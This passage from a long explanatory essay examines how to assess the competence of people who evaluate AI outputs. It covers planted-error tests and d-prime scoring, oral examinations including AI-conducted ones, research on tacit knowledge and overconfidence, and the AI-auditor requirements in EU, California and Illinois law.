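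"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example of it, and about the same share of those that involved editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time on yes-or-no questions about whether an example fitted the concept. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because its scale sets guessing at 100%. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may do much better.

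The experiment did not include people who copy from AI, but the same reasoning applies to them. If someone takes a concept inventory at home and copies from a chatbot, their answers reflect what the chatbot gets right and wrong. A good score then no longer rules out the human misunderstandings the test was built to detect. Even if the chatbot had every concept right, the score would still measure the chatbot's understanding, not the person's.

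People who can define a concept clearly sometimes can't use it, although Mancoridis and colleagues treat a clear definition as good evidence that they can. Osano points to research by Tall and Vinner on mathematics students who could state the formal definition of a limit but could not use it in a proof. The graduate students who could recite Archimedes' principle are a similar case. Asking for a definition is therefore a poor test even for people working alone, and evaluators should have to apply the concept.

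Competent people can fail transfer problems too. A professor may see a solution that the question writer missed, which might have happened with the one physics problem that the professor sorted differently. Experts also disagree about which principle is the main one when a solution needs two. Asking for a short reason with each answer helps a qualified marker spot these cases.

### Planted errors

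A grader's job is to find mistakes, so looking for planted errors resembles the work more closely than solving problems does. The hospital could take 80 sound answers and have a specialist change one step in each of 40 so that the conclusion becomes wrong. A second specialist would confirm that the altered answers are wrong and the rest are right. Graders would then mark all 80 in mixed order and say where the mistake is in each answer they reject.

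This test contains enough wrong answers to measure how well an evaluator finds them, whereas randomly chosen gold items will mostly be right answers if the model is good. Suppose again that the model is right 90% of the time. On randomly chosen items, Evaluator A approves everything and scores 90%. Evaluator B, the competent evaluator from the earlier example, wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, catches 80% of wrong ones and scores 93.5%.

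On 100 ordinary answers, ten of them wrong, B is expected to beat A by only 3.5 points, and about one time in nine she would tie with him or score lower by chance. On 40 planted errors, A is expected to find none and B 32. B would nearly always find between 27 and 37, so even 20 planted errors would be enough to tell the two apart.

Counting only the planted errors that someone finds would create a different problem, because it would reward evaluators who reject most answers. Evaluator C is suspicious by temperament and rejects 80% of all answers without understanding any of them, so he also finds 32 of the 40 planted errors. He can be distinguished from B because he rejects 32 of the 40 sound answers as well.

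| Evaluator | Expected score on 100 ordinary answers | Planted errors caught, out of 40 | Sound answers rejected, out of 40 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approves everything | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, judges competently | 93.5 | 32 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C, rejects 80% at random | 26 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

The last column combines the two rates into a measure from signal detection theory, *d-prime*:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

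z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For B, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.5. For C, the two shares are equal, so d′ is 0. A's shares are both zero, which z can't convert. The usual correction adds half a rejection to each count, which also gives a d′ of 0.

The formula assumes that every answer seems more or less suspicious to the grader, and that suspicion follows a normal curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. d′ is the distance between the two averages, and it does not depend on how suspicious an answer must seem before the grader rejects it. If B became more cautious and rejected 15% of right answers, with d′ still at 2.5, she would catch about 93% of wrong ones. Her score on ordinary answers would fall to about 86%, below A's, but she would miss only 0.7 wrong answers in every 100 answers instead of two. A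 hospital that worries more about overdoses than about extra rechecking might well prefer that.

Forty errors are enough to tell A from B, but not to measure B precisely. If she catches 32, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. Ghanem proposes planting faults to test the people and software that review AI-written code, and recommends reporting results separately for each kind. If the forty errors were split evenly among four kinds, a grader who caught eight of the ten errors of one kind could plausibly have a true rate for that kind anywhere from about 49% to 94%. A test of that length would show that the dermatologist misses nearly every kidney error, but it would not detect small differences between good graders.

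#### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used planted errors for years to check X-ray screeners. Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so a screener who misses bombs could work for a whole career without anyone finding out. *Threat image projection* is software that adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was not real and records whether the screener spotted it. Searches of ordinary passengers' bags also show how often screeners stop a harmless bag.

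An employer could insert errors into evaluators' daily work in the same way. Like other blind tests, this would measure people's normal attention, and might also improve it. Ghanem describes research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied.

The comparison has limits. Recognising a gun in a picture is a different skill from finding a flaw in an argument. A long argument may also take an hour to check, so evaluators can't see hundreds of planted errors a month. An employer must also track every altered answer and remove it before anyone uses the results, so that a wrong dose planted to test a grader, for example, never reaches a patient or a model's training data.

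#### Students who judged proofs

Accidental errors can be used like planted ones, provided someone qualified has already found them. Selden and Selden used such errors in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, the study Osano cites on how poorly undergraduates judge proofs. They showed eight students, who were studying mathematics or preparing to teach it, four arguments that other students had written as proofs of the same theorem. The study was small, but most of the eight had passed university mathematics courses, so their poor judgments are a reason not to accept coursework as evidence that someone can check an argument.

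The theorem, as Weber (2008) reports, was that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. An invented example shows how a bad argument for it can look good:

Suppose 3 divides n. Then n = 3k for some whole number k, so n² = 9k² = 3(3k²). Therefore 3 divides n².

The argument starts from what it should prove, although each line is correct and the whole has the form of a proof. It shows that if 3 divides n then 3 divides n², which is the converse of the theorem. Replacing 3 with 4 exposes the error. The same steps would show that 4 divides n² whenever it divides n, but 4 can divide n² without dividing n, as when n = 6 and n² = 36.

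A valid proof starts from the case where 3 does not divide n. Then n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and n² is 9k² + 6k + 1 or 9k² + 12k + 4. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 3 does not divide n² either.

An evaluator who checks only the algebra will approve the backwards argument, so it is a far better planted error than a wrong sign, which anyone who follows the steps could find. In a drug-dosing task, an equivalent error would be a correct calculation based on the wrong organ.

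#### How graders can beat the test, and how it can fail them

A specialist who plants an error has to rewrite everything that follows from the altered step. If they change the dose in the last line but leave the old figure in the explanation, a careful reader can spot the contradiction without knowing any pharmacology.

AI systems can find planted errors too. If the copyist's chatbot catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of sound answers, he will match B. The hospital can prevent this by supervising the test, or by choosing errors that leading AI systems approve, since the copyist will then approve them too. The second method has the same drawback as the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam, because an altered answer that every AI system approves may be right. Such answers need extra checking, and the hospital would have to replace them as AI systems improve.

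The sound answers need checking for the same reason. Suppose 10% of them contain a real error that nobody noticed, and B catches 80% of those. She will reject 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 80% = 12.5% of the supposedly sound answers, and her d′ will appear to be about 2.0 instead of 2.5 because she found errors that the people who made the test missed. Graders have to say where each mistake is, so someone qualified can review her objections and correct the score. The same requirement exposes C, who can reject answers at random but will seldom point to the right step.

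A high catch rate in a supervised test shows only that a grader can find errors. Ghanem suggests periodically measuring reviewers' unaided catch rate and comparing how often they overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a grader has approved all of its last 200 answers, he is almost certainly not checking them, however well he tested.

### What each kind of evaluator would do

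Some evaluators can judge an answer but have stopped doing so. The table therefore separates supervised tests from errors planted in ordinary work, where evaluators don't know which answers are tests and may have an AI system open. In the table's example, all the answers concern drug doses for patients with weak kidneys.

| Evaluator | Unaided test on common cases | Supervised transfer problems | Errors planted in ordinary work |
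|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacologist who judges for himself | High | High | Catches most, rejects few sound answers |
| Pharmacologist who now copies from AI | High | High | Catches only what the AI system catches |
| Dermatologist | Low | Low, with mistakes that fit one rule | Catches few |
| Someone who has memorised standard doses | High | Low | Catches errors in familiar cases only |
| Copyist | Low | Low | Catches only what the AI system catches |
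| Person who rejects nearly everything | About half right if half the answers are wrong | About half right if half the answers are wrong | Catches most, rejects most sound answers too |

No single column distinguishes all six. The unaided test on common cases doesn't distinguish the memoriser from the pharmacologist, and no supervised test can show that the pharmacologist has started to copy. Errors planted in ordinary work may not reveal the copying either if the AI system is very good, unless the system misses some of them.

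AI developers and researchers have used parts of these methods. When OpenAI developed CriticGPT, it had people insert bugs into code and compared how many the model and paid human reviewers found. Jain and colleagues compared raters with and without AI help on sentences that the AI system had misjudged. Both projects were designed to measure the AI assistance, not to decide which people were qualified. *Xpertbench* examined its applicants, but its description of recruitment doesn't specify whether the examination included transfer problems or planted errors. Trattner's protocol is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that its categories predict how well people work.

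## What can questioning an evaluator reveal?

An examiner who talks to a candidate can base each question on the last answer, whereas everyone who takes a written test gets the same questions. The examiner can ask why the candidate reached a verdict, change one fact and ask what follows, or ask what evidence would reverse the verdict.

Suppose two graders have both rejected the usual adult dose for the hospital's patient with weak kidneys. One is the pharmacologist, and the other has only learned the rule that people with kidney disease need lower doses. Because their verdicts are the same and correct, an examiner questions them both.

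| Examiner's question | Pharmacologist's reply | Rule-follower's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you reject the dose? | His kidneys should clear half the drug, but they work at a quarter of the normal rate, so it would build up. | He has kidney disease, so he needs a lower dose. |
| What if the liver removed 95% of the drug? | He would clear it at about 96% of the normal rate, so I would approve the usual dose. | I would still lower it, because of his kidneys. |
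| Should his first dose be lower too? | Not for this reason. Slow clearance matters once new doses add to what is left of the old ones. | Yes, every dose. |
| What would make you approve the original dose? | A new test showing healthy kidneys, or blood tests showing that the drug stays at a safe level. | A guideline that allowed it. |

The rule-follower's first reply is true, and a marker might well accept it in a written test. The second and third replies show that he is repeating a formula, because he applies it where it doesn't hold. His last reply is harder to judge. Good graders do consult guidelines, so the examiner would have to ask what the guideline could contain about this drug or patient that would justify the dose. The pharmacologist might also have memorised his own first reply, but probably not his next two.

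A written test could include all four questions, which resemble the transfer problems described earlier. But in a conversation, the examiner can follow up on an unclear answer. If the pharmacologist had just said "kidneys", he might have failed a written test, while an examiner would have asked him to go on.

In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe why they began giving students oral exams at New York University. Their students handed in well-argued project reports, but many could not explain a single decision in their own work when asked in class. An employer could test a grader the same way by picking ten of the grader's past verdicts and asking about each.

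### How reliable are oral examinations?

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In Germany, medical students take a national multiple-choice exam and then an oral one. *The impact of a dedicated training program for oral examiners* reports that nobody sets the content, expected standard or grading criteria for the oral exam in advance. A student's mark can therefore depend heavily on who asks the questions.

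Unstructured examinations like this are open to several biases. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering the German-speaking countries, lists examiners giving too much weight to first and last impressions, and the halo effect, in which one strong quality influences how examiners judge the candidate's other qualities. A grader who begins confidently may get credit for vague answers later. *Three years of experience with a workshop for medical specialty examiners* adds that examiners tend to test only factual knowledge, which a written exam could do more cheaply.

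In a structured oral examination, every candidate gets the same cases and prompts, and examiners mark the answers with a rubric. In *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (2026), Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues reviewed 102 studies from medical and related education and concluded that structured examinations are more reliable than traditional ones. The structured examinations had a median Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the parts of an examination rank the candidates, of 0.75. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, and improved from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardisation. Only six of the 102 studies concerned professional boards and certification, and about half had small samples, so these figures are a rough guide to what a certifying body would achieve.

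The review also found that an oral examination needs between six and ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between candidates, as opposed to luck with the case or the examiner. If r is the reliability of one case, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of k similar cases:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

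If a reliability of 0.80 takes ten cases, a single case has a reliability of about 0.29, or 0.40 if it takes six. At least 60% of the variation in scores from one case would then be noise. Three cases would have a reliability of only 0.55 to 0.67.

An employer with six examiners will usually learn more about a candidate if each examiner uses a different case than if all six judge the same one. Six opinions on one case average out differences in how strict the examiners are, but a candidate who happens to know that case well will impress all six.

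Reliable scores can still measure the wrong thing. In the studies that Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed, correlations between oral scores and practical clinical examinations ranged from 0.10 to 0.74, and some studies found no significant relationship between oral scores and later passing board certification. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, notes that oral examiners can pick out excellent candidates more easily than tell poor candidates from average ones. Yet employers are most likely to want an interview for those borderline candidates.

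#### Fluency and accent

People who speak quickly and confidently have an advantage in any oral examination. Fifteen of the studies in the medical review raised concerns about fairness, including gender bias, racial bias, and language barriers. Women sometimes scored lower because of bias, and structured formats reduced the problem.

One of the New York students said the hard part was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than knowing the material. Several others had worried beforehand that the software would misunderstand their accents. Ipeirotis and Rizakos didn't compare scores between groups of students, so they can't tell how much either problem lowered anyone's marks.

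Besides examining someone like the Polish-speaking chemist in her own language, an employer could let her type her answers or give her time to think before each reply. The rubric should give no marks for fluency unless the job requires it. Talking for longer doesn't prove knowledge, and the shortest examination in the first New York group, at nine minutes, earned the highest mark, 19 out of 20.

### When an AI system asks the questions

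According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), concern about AI-written work has become the central argument for oral examinations in computing courses. The paper also notes two longstanding limits of these exams: the examiner time required grows with the number of students, and examiners stay consistent only if they follow a script.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos tried to overcome both limits by having AI conduct and mark the examination. A voice agent questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026, first about their own projects and then about a case from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each marked the transcript on five criteria, read the other two models' marks and reasons, and then revised their own marks. The marking cost less than a dollar per student.

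After the models read one another's marks, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the first group and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the second. The higher figures are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that has seen two other marks no longer judges independently. The initial figures are a better guide, and both are below the usual threshold of 0.80. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that the models may have moved towards the same wrong answer, but point out that the models cited passages from the transcripts when they changed their marks.

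They also don't claim that the marks were correct. The course instructor and a teaching assistant marked the first group's examinations themselves, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model. After reading the evidence that the stricter models cited, the instructor accepted most of their deductions. The models may have been right or merely persuasive, and only a blind comparison with expert markers could settle which.

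The voice agent made mistakes that a trained human examiner would probably avoid. With the first group, it asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns and interrupted students who paused to think. Although instructed to choose one of eight cases at random, it chose the same case in six of its first seven examinations, so early students could have told later ones what to prepare. For the second group, a separate program chose the cases and another check reduced the share of questioning turns with several questions to 11%, but the interruptions continued.

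Students took the examination at home and recorded themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that anyone who rehearses until they can answer any follow-up question has learned the material, which seems right. But they concede that a fluent student could repeat answers from a second AI system through an earpiece without being caught by the transcript or the video. A copyist could pass the same way, so the employer needs someone in the room with the candidate. An AI examiner may also mark down a candidate who knows better than AI systems do, as with the AI interviews that data companies use for hiring.

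### People who can talk about work they can't do

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972 and later spent years at their conferences and workshops. He could discuss their work over dinner, but by his own account he couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. Collins calls this fluency *interactional expertise*, which differs from *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work itself.

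Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, tested the idea with a version of the imitation game, in which judges try to tell from the answers who is genuine and who is an impostor. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes the game played with specialists in that field. One physicist wrote seven technical questions. Another physicist answered them, and so did Collins, who is not a physicist. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then compared the two sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

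The rules helped Collins by prohibiting mathematical questions, on the grounds that physicists don't use mathematics when they talk in meetings or review papers. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* objects to this prohibition, and an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the magazine that mathematics was central to his work. One calculation would probably have exposed Collins, so an oral examination for evaluators should include some of the work they will have to do.

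Someone like Collins could still be a competent evaluator. He argues that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often judge work they couldn't do themselves, and a later experiment gives him some support. In 2015 he answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists and astronomers from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Several people then marked the answers in random order, awarding up to 32 points.

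| Markers | Gravitational-wave physicists | Collins | Other physicists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists who knew his research | 27 | 27 | 23 | 20 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

Collins separated the specialists from the other physicists and social scientists as clearly as the specialists did. He had acquired that ability over decades among physicists. Collins, Evans and colleagues found that judges could identify people who had not spent enough time in a specialist community. An oral examination by specialists should therefore catch most bluffers, though it may occasionally pass a non-specialist who, like Collins, has spent decades among specialists.

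Collins made one mistake in his marking, on a question about why a future detector would be underground. He thought the physicists were wrong because he believed the main reason was to escape gravitational disturbances from moving air. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins hadn't noticed that his knowledge was out of date, so an examiner should ask about something that changed recently.

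The bottom row of the table shows that the social scientists who didn't know the field gave everyone similar marks. Two physicists from other specialties later marked the answers too, and one of them gave every group between 17 and 19. An employer may therefore learn very little by having a general scientist interview a virologist.

A good rubric can partly make up for an examiner's lack of subject knowledge. *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry* reports that examiners from outside the specialty could reliably distinguish predefined levels of performance when they had standard cases and rating criteria. The specialists who write such criteria do some of the judging in advance. But predefined levels may differ more than real candidates do, and according to the study, structure can't entirely replace knowledge of the subject.

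### People who judge well and explain badly

Some experts, by contrast, rely on *tacit knowledge*, which they can use but can't fully put into words. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2014), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, argue that it has a place in both of Collins's kinds of expertise.

Specialists' knowledge includes whom to believe, which outsiders can't learn from a text. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it looked like a major discovery. When Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that only he had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with them. A physicist might be right to reject an AI system's answer for relying on that paper and still have trouble giving a technical reason.

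People can also be wrong about why they made a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of making a pendulum, but fewer than a third later said that his hint had helped. Some had also seen a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited that one instead.

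These results matter less for examiners than they may seem to. "Why did you reject this answer?" can mean "What is wrong with it?" or "What led you to reject it?", and Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns the second question. The pharmacologist may have paused because the dose looked odd and worked out afterwards why it was wrong. His explanation is still correct, so an examiner should grade it on its pharmacology, not on whether it describes how he thought.

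The evidence matters more when an employer wants to know how someone usually judges. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, with some accuracy, how much weight they gave different factors. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these experts were reciting rules from their training, and would have described a colleague's judgements just as well. Similarly, a grader might describe the rubric perfectly while scoring answers by their length.

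An employer can test an evaluator's reasoning better by watching how she judges cases than by asking her to describe her thinking. If she claims to consider kidney function, for example, she should give different verdicts on two cases that differ only in kidney function.

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that their data don't hold up after accounting for the cues that participants pick up from an experiment. Ericsson and Simon, quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, defended verbal reports in 1984 as a rich source of data. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments show that sincere explanations can be false but not how often they are.

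### Why evaluators overrate what they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated their understanding of how 48 items work.
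3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Mills and Keil (2004) recall in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that one of the questions in the fourth step was how to pick a cylinder lock. People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for how things work than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

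Later studies have found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that professional scientists may not be so different from everyone else. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. If so, an evaluator who uses a chatbot every day could sincerely overestimate how much she understands without it.

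Employers who ask graders to rate their own grasp of drug clearance are therefore asking about the kind of knowledge people overrate most. The dermatologist might sincerely give himself six out of seven. Such overconfidence weakens the safeguard, suggested earlier, of letting graders decline answers they don't feel able to judge, because they will grade some that they should have declined.

Asking evaluators to explain a subject before they rate their own knowledge of it should make the ratings more modest, but not necessarily more useful. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three studies that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The drop may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, so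 it can't show an employer which subjects an evaluator is weak in. The employer would do better to ignore the rating and have a specialist mark the explanation.

### When should an interview decide?

Questioning is most useful for finding out why someone got a particular result. Suppose a grader misses six planted errors about kidneys. A few questions may show whether she misread the laboratory reports, which a warning could fix, or doesn't know that kidney function affects drug doses.

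A poor interview should seldom overrule a strong result on the work itself. If a grader catches 36 of 40 planted errors under supervision and rejects few sound answers, but explains herself badly, the hospital can still use her verdicts. It might not want her to write rubrics or settle disputes, since both require her to explain her reasons. A candidate who speaks fluently but catches only 12 of the 40 errors should not grade drug doses.

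For someone near the pass mark, more test items will usually help more than an interview. Forty extra answers take a grader a few hours and, once prepared, need little of a specialist's time. An oral examination with six to ten cases could take specialists an hour or two per candidate and would require them to distinguish poor candidates from average ones, which oral examiners find hardest.

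## What do laws and professional standards require of AI auditors?

Regulators and members of the public who rely on an AI auditor's report usually have no say in who writes it and can't repeat the work, so several laws and standards set requirements for auditors in advance. Most require competence in general terms and let the auditor, or whoever hires the auditor, decide what counts as evidence of it.

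Rules for auditors also require *independence of interest*, meaning the auditor has nothing to gain from a particular finding. This is separate from competence. A virologist who owns shares in a developer may understand its safety tests perfectly and still have a reason to overlook a bad result, while an accountant with no shares may be impartial but unable to follow the argument. Independence of interest also differs from independent understanding, since someone with no stake in the company can still copy an AI system's verdicts.

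### Human oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". These people monitor a system in use rather than audit it, but they also have to notice when it is wrong.

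The provision does not define "necessary" or list acceptable evidence. The organisation chooses its own overseers, and national authorities can challenge the choice afterwards. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show that someone has the authority to overrule the system, but not that they would recognise a bad decision.

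The duty does not apply yet. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For AI built into regulated products, the duty now starts on 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The Omnibus also softened a more general duty to promote "AI literacy". AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that companies must still help their staff learn about AI but need not ensure that each person reaches a certain level. The Omnibus kept the competence requirement for overseers, which appears in the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

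The Act is stricter about some systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* notes that at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act requires them to check separately. Otherwise the second person could simply follow the first.

For some high-risk systems, the Act also requires an assessment by an outside organisation, called a *notified body*, which is closer to an auditor. Its staff must have experience and knowledge of the relevant kinds of AI system, and a national authority checks that the organisation qualifies.

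The Commission selects the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which advises it on general-purpose models and can warn it about dangerous ones. Article 68, already in force, requires members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. It doesn't require a particular degree, so someone like the unlicensed pharmacologist in the hospital example could be eligible, but it also doesn't require members to pass a test.

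### A public register in California

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. The first creates a register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Virologists whom a developer hires to test a model for its own purposes probably won't have to register.

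Auditors can register without passing an examination or holding any certifications. They must list any relevant certifications they do hold, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards they apply and give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The state's Government Operations Agency will publish the information next to a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

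The law requires that the people assigned to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it, including any specialist expertise it requires. Judging the team as a whole makes sense because few people are experts in all of microbiology, statistics and computer security. But the auditing firm decides whether its own team meets this requirement. The agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, and can remove a firm from the register after giving it a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem.

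Complaints don't reliably identify incompetent auditors. A developer that receives a lenient report has no reason to object, and outsiders rarely see the evidence behind it. The auditor's own employees are most likely to know about incompetent work, and the law prohibits firms from silencing or punishing employees who report violations. The law also allows the agency to adopt further standards of competence, which could later include an examination.

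The law treats licensed accountants differently, deeming them to meet its standards of independence and competence if they follow their own profession's rules. The California Board of Accountancy handles complaints against them. Their profession's rules also require competence, so licensed accountants must still understand the work. They know how to sample records and trace evidence, which is useful for checking whether a company followed its procedures. But their licence doesn't show whether they can judge a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens.

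Five of the law's seven professional standards concern auditors' independence. They include a ban on auditing one's own work and, in certain cases, a 12-month wait before auditing a former employer. Only one standard concerns competence, and the last requires auditors to follow any standards that the agency adds. The law probably focuses on independence because conflicts of interest are easier to prove than incompetence. An employment contract can show that someone worked for a developer last year, but no document shows that they would notice a faulty safety test.

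### Optional designation in California

The second California law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), allows the same agency to designate some auditors as *independent verification organisations*. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, proposed methods, and documents the agency can use to check their claims. The agency would therefore assess an auditor's competence before the work begins, which AB 1405 does not require. However, developers do not have to hire one of these organisations.

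The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", but it can decide what evidence to accept. A supervised test would be better evidence than CVs, though CVs would be the easiest choice. The agency could give applicants an invented safety report with planted errors, such as a biology test with a wrong answer key, and count how many they find.

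The agency must also convene working groups on its standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which skills an auditor needs, but their employers may later be audited by those who meet the criteria. The agency must be able to suspend or end an organisation's designation, and its procedures must take into account conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's competence.

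### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois requirement covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risks.

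The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. This experience shows that an auditor has hired experts, but not that its audits were accurate. A firm could also have employed specialists on an earlier project and assign none of them to the current audit, though the broader requirement of competence might still rule it out.

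The developer chooses the auditor, and the law does not provide for an examination or a public register. Its rules on money are much more precise. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

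The audit report must list the people who worked on it, and the lead auditor must sign it. These names could help readers more than a general assurance of competence. If the developer publishes the list unredacted, outsiders can check whether anyone on the team has relevant experience, and over several years could compare the same person's audits.

### International standards and an auditor's certificate

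Professional standards are usually voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. ISO/IEC 42006, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2025, covers organisations that audit and certify *AI management systems*. An AI management system is a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The standard requires auditing organisations to make sure that their auditors understand both AI and auditing, and a national accreditation body can check whether the organisations comply.

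ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certification organisations that describes several ways to evaluate auditors, including records, interviews, observation and examinations. Two accredited organisations could therefore use quite different evidence that their auditors are competent. Certification covers how a company manages its AI, not whether a particular model is safe, so an auditor who can confirm that a company reviews its tests every quarter may not be able to judge the quality of those tests.

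ISO/IEC 17024 covers organisations that certify people in any profession. It requires them to work out what the job requires, examine candidates fairly, renew certificates periodically and withdraw them when necessary. They must also protect their examinations from conflicts of interest, since an organisation that sells training might favour its own students. A certificate from an accredited organisation is good evidence that the organisation followed a sound procedure, but how much it proves about an AI auditor depends on what the examination covered.

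In 2025, ISACA, an association for information-technology auditors, launched a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a qualification in auditing or accountancy, such as ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor. They take a supervised exam of 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations (the largest part), and auditing tools and techniques.

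This combines a credential with an unaided test, which is more than any of the three American laws requires. But multiple-choice questions don't require a candidate to examine a real model or write an objection to a safety argument. Someone who knows the standard controls could pass without being able to find an error that nobody has described before.

ISACA bases its exams on studies of what people in the job do. This is evidence that the questions are relevant, but not that people with high scores do better audits. To show that, researchers would have to compare candidates' scores with the quality of their later work, as the medical studies compared doctors' scores with patients' deaths. There can't be much evidence of this kind yet, because the certificate is new and frontier developers are rarely audited. For now, the certificate is better evidence of general knowledge than of skill at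 judging frontier models.

The British government has so far preferred to build up the profession gradually. Its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, proposes forming a group of interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. These could later support professional certification or registration. The roadmap does not require anyone to hold a qualification.

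### What auditors and developers propose

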